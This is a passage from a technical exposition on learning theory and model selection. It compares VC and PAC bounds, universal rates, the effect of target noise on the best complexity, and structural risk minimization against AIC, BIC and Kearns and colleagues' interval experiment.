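Applying a bound of this kind to regression requires capping the squared loss and dividing by the cap. Suppose targets and predictions in the running example stay within an interval of length 8. The largest possible squared loss is then 64, and the estimation error of 0.05 becomes 0.0008 on the scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 1.07 on that scale is 68 in the original units, where the noise floor is 1. The table's value of d = 5 is also optimistic, because a proper version for squared loss needs the dimension of a class built from the losses, which is generally larger than the number of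 features.

### Sources of slack

Some of the slack comes from constants and logarithms. Seldin's version of the theorem has a larger constant and gives 1.47 where Vapnik's gives 1.07, for the same class and sample. Counting the labellings exactly would help a little. The yes/no functions that are positive where a polynomial of degree at most 4 is positive have VC dimension 5, and they can label 200 points on a line in about 129 million ways, not 15 billion. With this count the bound drops to 0.98. (Kearns and colleagues left out the logarithm when they turned a related bound into a selection rule.)

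The bound is also loose because it covers all functions at once, including those the learner would never pick. It limits each function's gap separately, although a learner only needs to compare functions with one another. In the running example, the training error of every function contains the average of the squared noise terms eᵢ². If the noise is Gaussian, this average has mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0.14 at n = 100. It moves all the training errors up or down together, so it does not affect which function has the smallest. A bound on the gap must still allow for this variation, which is one reason the gap shrinks like 1/√n while the estimation error of least squares shrinks like 1/n.

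The remaining source is the worst case over distributions. Measuring its effect requires a lower bound, and *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2016) gives a very precise one. For every class of VC dimension d and every learner, there is a distribution for which the expected estimation error is at least about 0.17√(d/n), once n is fairly large compared with d. For d = 5 and n = 100, this is 0.038, while Vapnik's bound only limits the estimation error to 2.14, more than fifty times as much. A little of the difference arises because the lower bound applies to an average and Vapnik's bound is a 95 percent guarantee. Most of it is slack that a better proof might remove, though Kontorovich and Pinelis think that finding the exact constant for the upper bound is beyond current methods.

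Both bounds shrink like √(d/n), apart from the logarithm, so the upper bound is called tight. This means that no learner can have a better guarantee for all distributions. The lower bound proves that for every learner there is a distribution on which its error is at least that large, but that distribution need not resemble the one that produced the user's data.

The hard distribution that Kontorovich and Pinelis use has d possible inputs, and the class contains every way of labelling them. For d = 5 and n = 100, the inputs are equally likely and one label occurs about 58 percent of the time at each. With around 20 examples per input, the wrong label is in the majority at an input roughly 23 percent of the time. Choosing the majority label then raises the error rate at that input by 17 percentage points, so the expected excess error is about 0.038.

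### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

This distribution stops being hard with more data. A sample of 10,000 examples has about 2,000 per input, and a label with a 58 percent share will almost always be the majority among them. The worst case for 10,000 examples is a different distribution, in which the more common label has a share of only 50.8 percent.

| Examples n | Share of the commoner label in the worst case | Estimation error in the worst case | Estimation error if the share stays at 58 percent |
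|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 0.012 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 0.004 | below 10⁻¹² |

The last column is a learning curve, which shows how a learner's expected error on one distribution changes as the sample grows. The worst-case column takes one point from each of many such curves. Someone who collects more data from the same source moves along one curve, because the source doesn't get harder to learn as the sample grows.

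Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues make this their main criticism of the PAC model in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020). They point out that to observe the PAC rate in an experiment, one would have to measure learning curves for many distributions and keep only the worst value at each sample size. They cite David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro's experiments, published in the early 1990s, as evidence that real curves can fall much faster.

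Their alternative is universal learning. A class is universally learnable at a rate R(n) if some learner's expected error on every distribution is at most C·R(cn) for all n, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. The PAC model requires the same constants for all distributions. Bousquet and colleagues prove that for yes/no functions and realizable targets, apart from a few trivial classes, the best universal rate is always exponential (e⁻ⁿ), linear (1/n) or arbitrarily slow.

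Finite classes have exponential rates, because if the smallest nonzero error in the class is ε, the chance that any imperfect function fits all n examples is at most the number of functions times (1 − ε)ⁿ. Thresholds on a line, which output yes from some point onwards, have a linear rate, as in the PAC model. The class of all functions is also learnable, but arbitrarily slowly. Some classes that are not PAC learnable still have an exponential universal rate.

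Noise changes the rates for yes/no functions. In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) drop the assumption of realizability and study learners that minimize the training error. Finite classes still have exponential rates, but infinite classes with finite VC dimension have the rate o(n^(−1/2)). This means that on each distribution the error eventually falls faster than 1/√n, but no specific faster rate holds for all distributions. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) allow any learner and find one more possible rate, just short of exponential, for some infinite classes.

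*Universal Rates for Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) assumes exact targets. If a prediction counts as wrong when it misses by more than a fixed γ, there are again three rates, up to logarithmic factors. With the absolute loss there are infinitely many, because the scale is no longer fixed and a class can be easy to learn at coarse scales but harder at fine ones.

The result closest to ordinary regression is for noisy targets and squared loss. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, consider a finite list of M functions, with targets and predictions between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the difference in risk between the best function on the list and the best of the functions that are worse than it. They show that the function with the smallest training error is one with the lowest risk on the list, except with probability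 at most

M · exp(−nΔ²/8)

This falls exponentially as n grows, while the worst-case excess over the best function on the list falls only like √(ln M / n). The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that any given inferior function has a lower training error than the best one, then applies a union bound to cover the whole list.

The two criteria can also favour different methods. In the worst case, averaging the predictions of several functions beats picking one, with an excess of order ln M / n, because the squared loss of an average prediction equals the average of the squared losses minus the variance of the predictions. If two functions predict 0.3 and 0.7, the midpoint has a loss 0.04 lower than their average loss, whatever the target is. On a fixed problem, however, several popular averaging methods lose the exponential rate because they always give some weight to inferior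 functions. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that the averaging method Q-aggregation is optimal by both criteria for finite lists. For some infinite lists, no method can be optimal by both.

Universal rates describe a person's situation better than PAC rates do, but she still can't use them to calculate how many examples she needs. With M = 10, the formula above guarantees the right choice with 95 percent probability once she has about 4,200 examples if Δ = 0.1, or about 424,000 if Δ = 0.01. She would have to know the risks to know Δ, and then she could choose without the formula. The rates also don't rank the classes she is comparing. If she uses polynomials of degree 1, 2 or 20 as yes/no classifiers, each degree gives an infinite class with finite VC dimension, so by Hanneke and Xu's theorem all three classes have the same universal rate.

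### Whether a loose bound can still rank the classes

A bound that is too high might still rank classes correctly if it is equally too high for all of them. Yaser Abu-Mostafa and colleagues defend the VC bound this way in a 2012 textbook, quoted in Neal's *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019). They write that the bound "tends to be equally loose for different learning models" and that, in real applications, models with a lower VC dimension tend to generalize better, so the bound can serve as a relative guide.

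Whether equally loose bounds rank two classes correctly depends on how we measure looseness. The upper bound on a class's risk is its true risk plus some slack, so the difference between two classes' bounds is the difference between their risks plus the difference between their slacks. The bounds are therefore sure to rank the classes correctly only if the slacks differ by less than the risks do.

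A bound that is too high by the same factor for every class can still lead to the wrong choice of class. In the running example with n = 100, the expected risk is the expected training error plus the average gap of 0.02m, and it is lowest at four features. Suppose a bound on the gap is exactly ten times too large for every class, so that it adds 0.2m instead. The totals for one, two and three features are then 1.52, 1.46 and 1.59, and they keep rising after that. The lowest total is at two features, where the excess risk is 0.103, compared with 0.045 at four. The bound puts the gaps in the right order, but minimizing the total still picks the wrong class because the inflated gap is added to a training error that is not inflated.

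Vapnik's bound is much further from meeting the condition. If we treat the number of features as d, then for n = 100 and δ = 0.05 it limits the gap to 0.68 for one feature and 1.00 for four, an increase of about 0.32. The true risk is 0.298 lower for four features, which is only 0.0047 after dividing by 64 to bring the loss into the range from 0 to 1. The increase in the limit is thus almost 70 times the decrease in risk, so the bound ranks one feature ahead of four, although one feature has more than seven times the excess risk. Reversing this order would take about 1.7 million examples.

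The slack can also differ between fits that have the same risk. In the drug trial with five doses, the best fits of degree 4 and degree 20 have the same training error and the same risk. With 10,000 patients, the formula gives 0.14 for degree 4 (d = 5) and 0.26 for degree 20 (d = 21), so the difference of 0.12 is all slack.

When all the candidates have the same dimension, such as polynomials with five coefficients and sums of five waves, the formula adds the same amount to each training error. Their ranking is therefore the same as it would be by training error alone.

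Models with a lower VC dimension may well tend to generalize better in many applications, and in the running example the gap between risk and training error does grow with the number of features. But this pattern does not follow from the bound. Neal notes that an upper bound that rises with the VC dimension does not show that a class with a high VC dimension will have a high test error. Showing that would require a lower bound that applies to the cases people meet in practice. Kontorovich and Pinelis's lower bound does rise with d, but only for distributions they chose for their difficulty.

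## How noise in the targets moves the best complexity

The amount of noise in the targets affects which class is best but not the dimension of any class. In the running example with 100 points, suppose that only the noise variance σ² changes. The approximation errors stay the same, while the estimation error σ²m/n changes in proportion to σ². The expected excess risk is then as follows.

| Features m | σ² = 4 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.04 |
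|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.103 | 0.0841 |
| 3 | **0.141** | 0.051 | 0.0220 |
| 4 | 0.165 | **0.045** | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.201 | 0.051 | 0.0033 |
| 6 | 0.240 | 0.060 | **0.0027** |
| 7 | 0.280 | 0.070 | 0.0029 |

The best number of features is three at a noise variance of 4, four at 1, and six at 0.04. Using three features at the lowest noise level gives eight times the excess risk of using six, while using six at the highest noise level gives 1.7 times the excess risk of using three.

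As before, feature number j pays only if it lowers the approximation error by more than it raises the estimation error, that is, if

**θⱼ² > σ²/n**

At n = 100 the threshold is 0.04, 0.01 or 0.0004, depending on the noise. The squared coefficients are 1, 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156, 0.0039, 0.00098, 0.00024 and so on. Three of them exceed 0.04, four exceed 0.01 and six exceed 0.0004.

Noise variance and sample size affect the best m only through their ratio, so dividing the noise variance by four has the same effect as collecting four times as many points. In this example either change adds exactly one feature, because each squared coefficient is a quarter of the one before. If the squared coefficients fell more slowly, like 1/j², the best numbers of features at the three noise levels would be about 5, 10 and 50.

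Vapnik's formula contains n, d and δ but not σ². For four features and 100 points it gives 1.00 at all three noise levels, and rescaling it by a constant would not help. The expected gap between training error and risk is 2σ²m/n, so the correct penalty at variance 1 is 0.02 per feature. If we keep that penalty at variance 0.04, the expected training error plus penalty is lowest at three features instead of six. At variance 4, each added feature lowers the expected training error by more than 0.04, mostly by fitting noise, but adds only 0.02 in penalty. The total therefore falls until m reaches 100, where the fit reproduces every target and the expected excess risk is 4. More noise makes this rule select more complex classes when it should select simpler ones. Criteria such as AIC and BIC avoid the problem by scaling the penalty with the noise variance.

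### What noise costs in PAC theory

PAC theory deals with noise mainly by distinguishing realizable from agnostic learning. For yes/no functions, the sample size needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε in the realizable setting, which excludes noise, and generally as 1/ε² in the agnostic setting, which allows it.

Without noise, a single mistake rules out a function. Given M functions, the union bound shows that ln(M/δ)/ε examples are enough to rule out every function with risk above ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 functions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 990 examples.

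With noise, even the best function makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with two coins, one landing heads 49 percent of the time and the other 51 percent. It is always possible to tell them apart with enough flips. The share of heads in n flips has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, so doing so correctly 95 percent of the time takes about 6,800 flips. Halving the difference between the coins quadruples that number. For the 1,000 functions, the uniform convergence argument requires 2 ln(2M/δ)/ε² examples, or about 212,000 at the same accuracy and confidence as before.

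Many problems lie between these two cases. Let τ be the risk of the best function in the class. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, give a bound for empirical risk minimization that depends on τ. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, the estimation error is at most

√(τ d ln(1/τ) / n) + d ln(n/d) / n

When τ is zero, only the second term remains, which shrinks faster as n grows. The first term shrinks with τ because the variance of an error rate estimated from n examples is about τ/n when τ is small. For d = 5 and n = 10,000, √(τd/n) is 0.011 at τ = 0.25 and 0.002 at τ = 0.01, while d/n is 0.0005 in both cases.

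Hanneke and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no learner that returns a function from the class can avoid the extra factor √ln(1/τ). They construct a learner that avoids it except when τ is very small. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) determines the sample complexity at every fixed τ, up to constant factors.

τ rises with the noise, but it is also positive when the labels are clean and the class is too simple to fit them. This misfit can cause the slow rate by itself. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study noiseless labels that follow a fixed function outside the class. If two functions in the class can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs, the required sample size still grows at least like 1/ε². This condition holds for thresholds on a line and for most other classes with continuous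 inputs.

This happens because an irregular labelling can look like noise when the learner has seen only a few of the labels. One proof by Ben-David and colleagues fixes the labels in advance by tossing slightly biased coins, and the learner has to find out which way the coins are biased. Memorizing labels helps only with inputs that come up again. If no two functions in the class disagree on more than K inputs, memorizing restores the 1/ε rate. For a fixed VC dimension and confidence level, the sample size then grows like K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

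### Why squared loss can be cheaper

Regression with squared loss can often keep the 1/ε rate despite noise. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, showed that for a convex class with finite pseudo-dimension, a sample size on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε) is enough at a fixed confidence level. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. Polynomials of degree at most k form a convex class, and so do weighted sums of the first m features. For many non-convex classes, a learner that must return a function from the class needs on the order of 1/ε² examples.

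Suppose that the target is 0 or 1, the inputs carry no information, and the class contains only the constants 0 and 1. If the target is 1 with probability 0.51, predicting 1 has a risk of 0.49 and predicting 0 has a risk of 0.51, so the learner has to work out which way a nearly fair coin is biased. At the probability that makes the expected estimation error largest for a sample of n examples, that error is about 0.17/√n.

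If the class is enlarged to all constants between 0 and 1, the best constant is the mean of the target. The learner predicts the sample mean, and its expected estimation error is at most 1/(4n). Reducing this error to 0.001 takes 250 examples, compared with about 29,000 for the class of two constants. The larger class is easier to learn, although both have pseudo-dimension 1.

To see why convexity helps in general, take any function f in the class and subtract the loss of the best function h\* from the loss of f on one pair (x, y):

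(f(x) − h\*(x))² + 2(f(x) − h\*(x))(h\*(x) − y)

In a convex class, the expected value of the second term cannot be negative. If it were, moving slightly from h\* towards f would lower the risk, and h\* would not be the best function. The risk of f therefore exceeds that of h\* by at least the mean squared distance between their predictions.

So if the risk of f is only ε above that of h\*, its predictions are typically within √ε of those of h\*. With bounded targets, the difference between their losses on one example then also has a standard deviation of order √ε. The average difference over n examples has a standard deviation of order √(ε/n), which drops below ε once n exceeds order 1/ε. But the constants 0 and 1 can have almost the same risk while making very different predictions, so comparing them remains hard.

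*Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* pointed out an error in the proof of the lower bound for non-convex classes and showed that fast rates are possible for "most" targets even without convexity. Lee and colleagues acknowledged the error in their *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"* (2008), and confirmed the bound for finite-dimensional classes and many others, including sums of a fixed number of threshold functions. Variable selection also produces non-convex classes. For example, the functions that use at most three out of ten features form a non-convex class, because the average of two of them may use six.

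In the running example, every class is convex and the estimation error σ²m/n shrinks like 1/n at every noise level, yet the best m moves from three to six as the noise level changes. A rate describes how the error of one class falls as n grows, and it leaves out constant factors such as σ².

### Bounded targets and the missing variance

The constants in the standard bounds for bounded predictions and targets do not depend on the noise variance either. *Learning without Concentration* (Mendelson, 2014) criticizes a well-known theorem of this type for convex classes with predictions and targets between −1 and 1. The theorem excludes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. For targets within the interval, it gives the same bound whether they are noisy or exact.

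The noise variance drops out during the proof. The slope of the squared loss is bounded on a fixed interval, so the proof can replace differences in loss with a constant times differences in prediction. That constant depends on the interval's width and must allow for the largest possible noise rather than the noise actually present. Narrowing the interval when the noise is low helps only up to a point, because the interval must still contain all the values of the true function.

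Mendelson gives an example with N inputs, each randomly 1 or −1. The class contains the linear functions whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most R. The target is one of these functions plus noise that is either σ or −σ. With enough data, the standard theorem gives a bound of order R²N/n on the estimation error, where n is the number of examples, but the correct order is σ²N/n. For R = 10 and σ = 0.1, R²N/n is 10,000 times as large as σ²N/n. Without noise, the error drops to zero after a number of examples proportional to N, while the standard bound stays positive.

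Mendelson's own theorem allows unbounded targets. Its proof averages the same difference in loss as above over the sample and treats the two terms separately. Least squares can return f only if this average is zero or negative, so it is enough to show that the squared distance outweighs the product with the noise for every f far from h\*.

The squared distance does not involve the targets, and the proof needs only a lower bound on its average. An occasional huge value can't invalidate a lower bound, though it could make a two-sided estimate inaccurate. Mendelson therefore needs only a "small-ball" condition: for any two functions in the class, the difference between their predictions must reach a fixed fraction of its root mean square with at least some fixed probability.

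The product term contains the noise, so it shrinks as the noise decreases. When the noise is low, the error comes mainly from functions that agree with h\* on the sampled inputs but differ from it elsewhere. Chance correlations between the noise and the functions in the class become the main source when the noise is high. The running example measures risk only at the sampled inputs, so its estimation error, σ²m/n, comes entirely from these correlations.

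### Heavy-tailed noise

Assuming a bounded range is often a tolerable approximation for Gaussian noise, because the largest of 100 noise terms is typically about 2.7σ in size, and the largest of 10,000 about 4σ. Heavy-tailed noise produces extreme values far more often, even when its variance is finite.

*When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) considers a forecaster that combines the predictions of K experts over T rounds. A guarantee based on the range limits the forecaster's total extra loss, compared with the best expert, to 2 ln K times the expected largest squared error. For any T, there are targets with limited variance for which that expected error is of order T, so the guarantee allows a constant extra loss per round, however large T is.

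Other methods of analysis give better results. *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (2025) studies kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible function by least squares with a penalty on its size. Its bounds on excess risk under heavy-tailed noise resemble those for bounded noise. The best penalty strength still balances approximation error against variance.

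Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, make no assumption about the inputs and require only that the mean of y² is at most s² at every input. They analyse a method that fits d weights to n examples by least squares, then clips its predictions to between −s and s. Its expected risk exceeds that of the best linear function by at most 8s²d/(n + 1).

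This bound allows heavy tails, but it does not depend on the noise variance alone, since s² also includes the size of the true function. Mourtada and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable without assumptions about the inputs, using an example with no noise. The input is nearly always 0, where the target is also 0, but with probability 1/n it takes another value, where the target is either s or −s. About 37 percent of samples miss the rare input and so don't reveal the sign. Any prediction there is then off by at least s for one of the two signs, which adds at least s²/n to the risk. Mendelson's small-ball condition excludes such cases when n is large, because the functions in the class differ only at a very rare input.

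Rare inputs can also distort the fit itself. Suppose the pair (x, y) is (1, 1) with probability 1 − 1/n and (√n, 0) otherwise, and the class contains the lines through the origin. In about 2 percent of large samples, the rare pair occurs at least four times and pulls the slope down to 1/5 or less. The predictions at x = 1 are then much too low, and the risk is at least 0.1 above that of the best line, however large n is. This failure does not show in the average over samples, because in samples without the rare pair the cut-off predictions have lower risk than every line. Mourtada and colleagues construct a more elaborate estimator that avoids such failures with high probability but loses a logarithmic factor.

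A bound for unbounded losses may also contain quantities that the user does not know. In *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) discuss bounds on the average risk of a randomly drawn function. One of these requires only that the loss have a finite second moment, but its formula includes that moment, which is hard to estimate from the training data. They also tried two other bounds for unbounded losses on an image classifier. The values, 5.17 and 5.08, hardly fell during training and were more than twice the untrained network's test loss of 2.30.

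### Whether the true function has to be in the class

Beheshti and Shamsi object that PAC learning assumes the hypothesis class contains the true function, which a user usually can't know. This is true of the realizable definition, which they use. That definition also requires exact targets. Their own regression model adds Gaussian noise to the true function, so the definition doesn't cover it even when the class contains that function.

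The objection does not apply to agnostic learning. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the inventors of agnostic learning chose the name because designers of learning algorithms "may have no prior knowledge about the target function". In the running example, no class with fewer than 100 features contains the true function, but the agnostic definition still applies.

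The agnostic guarantee does not determine which class to choose, because it does not limit the approximation error. At noise variance 4, the class with one feature has an expected estimation error of only 0.04, but its excess risk is 0.373, compared with 0.141 for the class with three features.

Knowing which class contains the true function would not identify the best complexity either. Suppose the true function used only the first six features. At noise variance 4, the six-feature class would contain it but have an expected excess risk of 0.24, compared with 0.14 for the three-feature class, which would not contain it. Beheshti and Shamsi's proposal, ε-CoAC, does take the noise into account when comparing classes.

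### Estimating the noise variance

To apply the rule θⱼ² > σ²/n, a person needs an estimate of σ². The usual one multiplies the training error by n/(n − m), to make up for the noise that the fit has absorbed. In the running example its expected value is

σ² + (approximation error) · n/(n − m)

When the true noise variance is 0.04, a fit with one feature estimates it as 0.377 on average, more than nine times the true value, because the estimate counts as noise everything the class cannot express. With ten features, the approximation error is negligible, and for Gaussian noise the estimate has a standard deviation of about 15 percent of σ². That is accurate enough for most purposes. At n = 100, for example, four features are best for any noise variance between about 0.39 and 1.56.

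But this only works if ten features are enough. If the thirtieth feature also had a squared coefficient of 1, the ten-feature fit would overstate the noise variance by 1.11. The procedure is therefore circular, because estimating the noise requires a model that is already rich enough, and the person is trying to find out how rich the model should be. Using a very large model for safety makes the estimate less precise. With 90 features and 100 points, the estimate's standard deviation is about 45 percent of σ².

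Repeated measurements at the same inputs avoid the circularity. In the drug trial with five doses, no function of the dose can explain why patients on the same dose respond differently, so the variance within each dose group estimates the noise without any choice of class. With 100 patients, this estimate is about as precise as the ten-feature estimate. Data sets with several continuous inputs rarely contain such repeats.

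## Turning the bounds into a rule for choosing complexity

The person with 100 points needs a rule for choosing a class from her training errors, preferably without knowing the noise variance. Structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s, derives such a rule directly from the bounds. With the proven bounds, it chooses classes that are far too simple, so people use versions that follow the theory less closely and lack its guarantee.

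### Structural risk minimization

SRM starts from a nested sequence of classes H₁ ⊆ H₂ ⊆ H₃ ⊆ …, which the user fixes before looking at the data. In each class Hₖ, the learner finds the function with the smallest training error and adds a penalty, pen(k), to that error. The penalty is chosen so that, with high probability, every function in Hₖ has a risk within pen(k) of its training error. The sum is then an upper bound on the function's risk, and the learner returns the function with the smallest sum.

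The bounds must hold for all classes at once, so the total failure probability δ has to be divided among them. Class k can get the share δ/(k(k + 1)), because these shares add up to at most δ however long the sequence is. Dividing δ this way loosens the bounds only slightly. For class 20, it adds ln 420, or about 6, to the numerator in Vapnik's formula, where the complexity term for d = 20 and n = 100 is already 66.

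Let f̂ be the function that SRM returns, k̂ its class, and h_k the function with the smallest risk in class k. Then for every k,

R(f̂) ≤ T(f̂) + pen(k̂) ≤ T(h_k) + pen(k) ≤ R(h_k) + 2 pen(k)

The middle step holds because SRM chose the smallest sum, and the outer steps hold because training error and risk differ by at most the penalty. The excess risk of f̂ is therefore at most the smallest value, over all k, of the approximation error of class k plus 2 pen(k), and the learner does not need to know which k attains it.

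This is the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error, with an upper bound in place of the estimation error. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* describes SRM in this way and adds that a distribution-free upper bound "may be too conservative for specific distributions". In the worst case over suitable families of distributions, no classification method can improve on SRM by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. But the person with 100 points is dealing with only one distribution, and in the running example Vapnik's bound ranks one feature ahead of four.

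### A practical formula for regression

For regression there is a version of the bound that multiplies the training error instead of adding to it. For a class of dimension d it has the form

risk ≤ training error / (1 − c√E), where E = a₁ [d(ln(a₂n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n

The bound is infinite if c√E is 1 or more. The constant c depends on how heavy the tails of the loss are, and the worst case over distributions requires a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2. If we also set c = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 100, the formula multiplies the training error by 2.9 for one feature and by 51 for four. With five or more features, the bound is infinite.

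Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, therefore use a formula with practical values. They set c, a₁ and a₂ to 1 and let δ be 4/√n, or 1 if that is smaller. With p = d/n, the formula becomes

**estimated risk = training error / (1 − √(p − p ln p + ln n/(2n)))**

At n = 100, the formula multiplies the training error by 1.39 for one feature and 1.78 for four, and the multiplier becomes infinite only at 80 features. But the constants now come from experience with data, not from a proof, so the formula has the form of a VC bound without the guarantee. Even the nominal confidence is only 60 percent at n = 100, since δ is 0.4.

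The multiplicative penalty depends on the noise, unlike Vapnik's additive penalty. It is proportional to the training error, which is roughly the noise variance in a class with little approximation error. The user therefore doesn't need to estimate the noise separately, and changing the units of the targets doesn't change the chosen complexity.

### AIC and BIC

The main alternatives come from statistics. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s, estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, approximates the probability that a model is the true one, given the data. For least squares with m features and a known noise variance, they amount to choosing the m with the smallest value of

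**AIC: training error + 2σ²m/n**

**BIC: training error + (ln n)σ²m/n**

BIC has the larger penalty for any n of 8 or more.

The general derivation of AIC assumes a large sample, smooth models with few parameters relative to the sample size, and a model that is true or nearly so. Least squares at fixed inputs requires fewer assumptions, because 2σ²m/n is exactly the expected gap between training error and risk even if the class does not contain the true function. BIC assumes that the candidates include the true model and that none of them is greatly favoured in advance. Under these conditions, the probability that BIC selects the true model tends to 1 as n grows. Selecting the true model is a different aim from predicting well with 100 points, for which a model smaller than the true one may be better.

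The following table applies the three rules to the expected training errors in the running example, with n = 100 and noise variance 1. AIC and BIC use the true noise variance.

| Features m | Expected training error | Practical VC formula | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.323 | 1.841 | 1.343 | 1.369 |
| 2 | 1.063 | **1.631** | 1.103 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 1.645 | 1.051 | **1.129** |
| 4 | 0.965 | 1.717 | **1.045** | 1.149 |
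| 5 | 0.951 | 1.802 | 1.051 | 1.182 |
| 6 | 0.940 | 1.888 | 1.060 | 1.217 |

The VC formula selects two features, AIC four and BIC three. The VC formula estimates risk poorly (it gives 1.72 for four features, where the risk is 1.045), but only the position of its minimum matters for choosing a class. Two features beat three by a narrow margin. Moving from two to three multiplies the penalty factor by 1.082, so the training error would have to fall by 7.6 percent to compensate, but it falls by only 6.8 percent.

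At other noise levels the choices are as follows, with the expected excess risk in brackets.

| Noise variance | Best m | Practical VC formula | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 (0.141) | 1 (0.373) | 3 (0.141) | 2 (0.163) |
| 1 | 4 (0.045) | 2 (0.103) | 4 (0.045) | 3 (0.051) |
| 0.04 | 6 (0.0027) | 5 (0.0033) | 6 (0.0027) | 5 (0.0033) |

The VC formula correctly chooses more features as the noise falls, but it always chooses too few. This more than doubles the excess risk at the two higher noise levels and raises it by about a fifth at the lowest. BIC also chooses too few features, but by a smaller margin.

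This calculation covers only one example, and it favors AIC. With expected training errors and the true noise variance, AIC is bound to select the best class, because its penalty equals the expected gap. In a real data set the training errors vary, and a useless feature can look useful by chance. If the noise is Gaussian, a single useless feature lowers the training error enough to be added about 16 percent of the time under AIC, about 3 percent under BIC at n = 100, and about 1 percent under the VC formula in the step from three features to four. A severe penalty therefore reduces the chance of adding a useless feature, but it also leaves out some features that would have helped.

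AIC and BIC also need the noise variance, which brings back the problem of estimating it. A common workaround is to replace the training error with its logarithm and drop σ² from the penalty. In the example, the logarithmic versions lead to the same choices among classes with up to ten features. They fail if the list extends to 100 features, because the training error is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

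### An experiment with intervals

Kearns and colleagues compared selection rules on a classification problem where they could compute every risk exactly. They drew inputs uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, which they divided into 100 equal segments with alternating labels. They then flipped each label in the sample with probability 20 percent. Class d contained the functions that switch between yes and no at most d times, so its VC dimension was d. For each d, a program found a function with the smallest possible training error, which is infeasible for most classes of yes/no functions. The samples ranged from 1 to 3,000 examples.

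One of the rules was Vapnik's version of SRM for yes/no functions, which chooses the d that minimizes

training error + (d/n)(1 + √(1 + (training error) · n/d))

The proven version has d(ln(2n/d) + 1) in place of d. Kearns and colleagues dropped the logarithmic factor because it made the rule uncompetitive in their experiments.

A rough calculation shows how much the logarithmic factor matters. A constant function, which never switches, gets about half of the labels wrong, while the true function gets about 20 percent wrong because of the noise. With 2,000 examples, the proven version gives the constant function a score of 0.5 and the true function a score of 0.2 plus a penalty of 0.55. It therefore selects the constant function, which is no better than guessing, and it needs about 5,000 examples to select the true function. Without the logarithm, the penalty at 2,000 examples is 0.16, and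 about 900 examples are enough.

Even the trimmed rule chose too few switches on small samples. It chose about 40 with 500 examples and reached 100 only at about 1,500 examples. Kearns and colleagues then halved the penalty. The rule now approached 100 switches sooner and had a lower risk on small samples, but on larger ones it chose more than 100 and fitted the noise, and the number fell back only slowly as the sample grew.

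The other penalty-based rule used the minimum description length principle, which measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels. A function with more switches takes more bits to describe but can leave fewer mistakes to list. With 500 examples, a function that fits every label has roughly 200 switches and no mistakes to list, and describing it takes about 0.97 bits per example. Describing the true function and its mistakes takes about 1.44, so the rule chose the perfect fit, noise included. At 2,000 examples the figures are 0.92 and 1.01, so the rule still chose the perfect fit. By 4,000 examples they are 0.91 and 0.89, and the rule was choosing the right number of switches. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, it was still not doing so at 15,000 examples.

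Fitting the noise was sometimes less harmful than missing real intervals. Below about 1,000 examples, the VC rule missed so many intervals that the description-length rule had the lowest risk of all. Between about 1,000 and 2,500 examples, the VC rule was best. Above about 2,500, the differences were small.

Kearns and colleagues also held out 10 percent of the examples and chose the function that made the fewest errors on them. This method came fairly close to the best at every sample size, though it was never the best, and it did much better than each penalty rule where that rule was weak. Its choices approached 100 switches faster than the VC rule's and overshot that number less than the description-length rule's.

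The experiment covers one kind of target and yes/no labels, so the sample sizes at which the ranking of the rules changes do not carry over to regression. Adjusting the size of a penalty by hand causes the same trouble in regression.

### Why no fixed penalty suits every problem

Kearns and colleagues prove that this trouble extends beyond the rules they tried. Their result covers every rule that scores each class using only its training error and its ratio of complexity to sample size, d/n, as long as the score rises with both. For any sample size, there are two problems such that every rule of this kind has a risk well above the best available on at least one of them. The gap does not shrink as the sample grows.

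In one of them, a noise problem, the true label is always no, but some labels are flipped at random. The classes are the intervals from the experiment. The best choice is zero switches, but the training error falls steadily as the number of switches grows, because each new switch can fit more of the flipped labels.

The other is a parity problem. Each input is a long string of zeros and ones, and the true label depends on whether the first n/2 positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. Class d contains parity functions that use only the first d positions. Until d reaches n/2, no function in the class predicts better than chance, and the training error hardly changes. At d = n/2, the fit becomes perfect on both the sample and new data.

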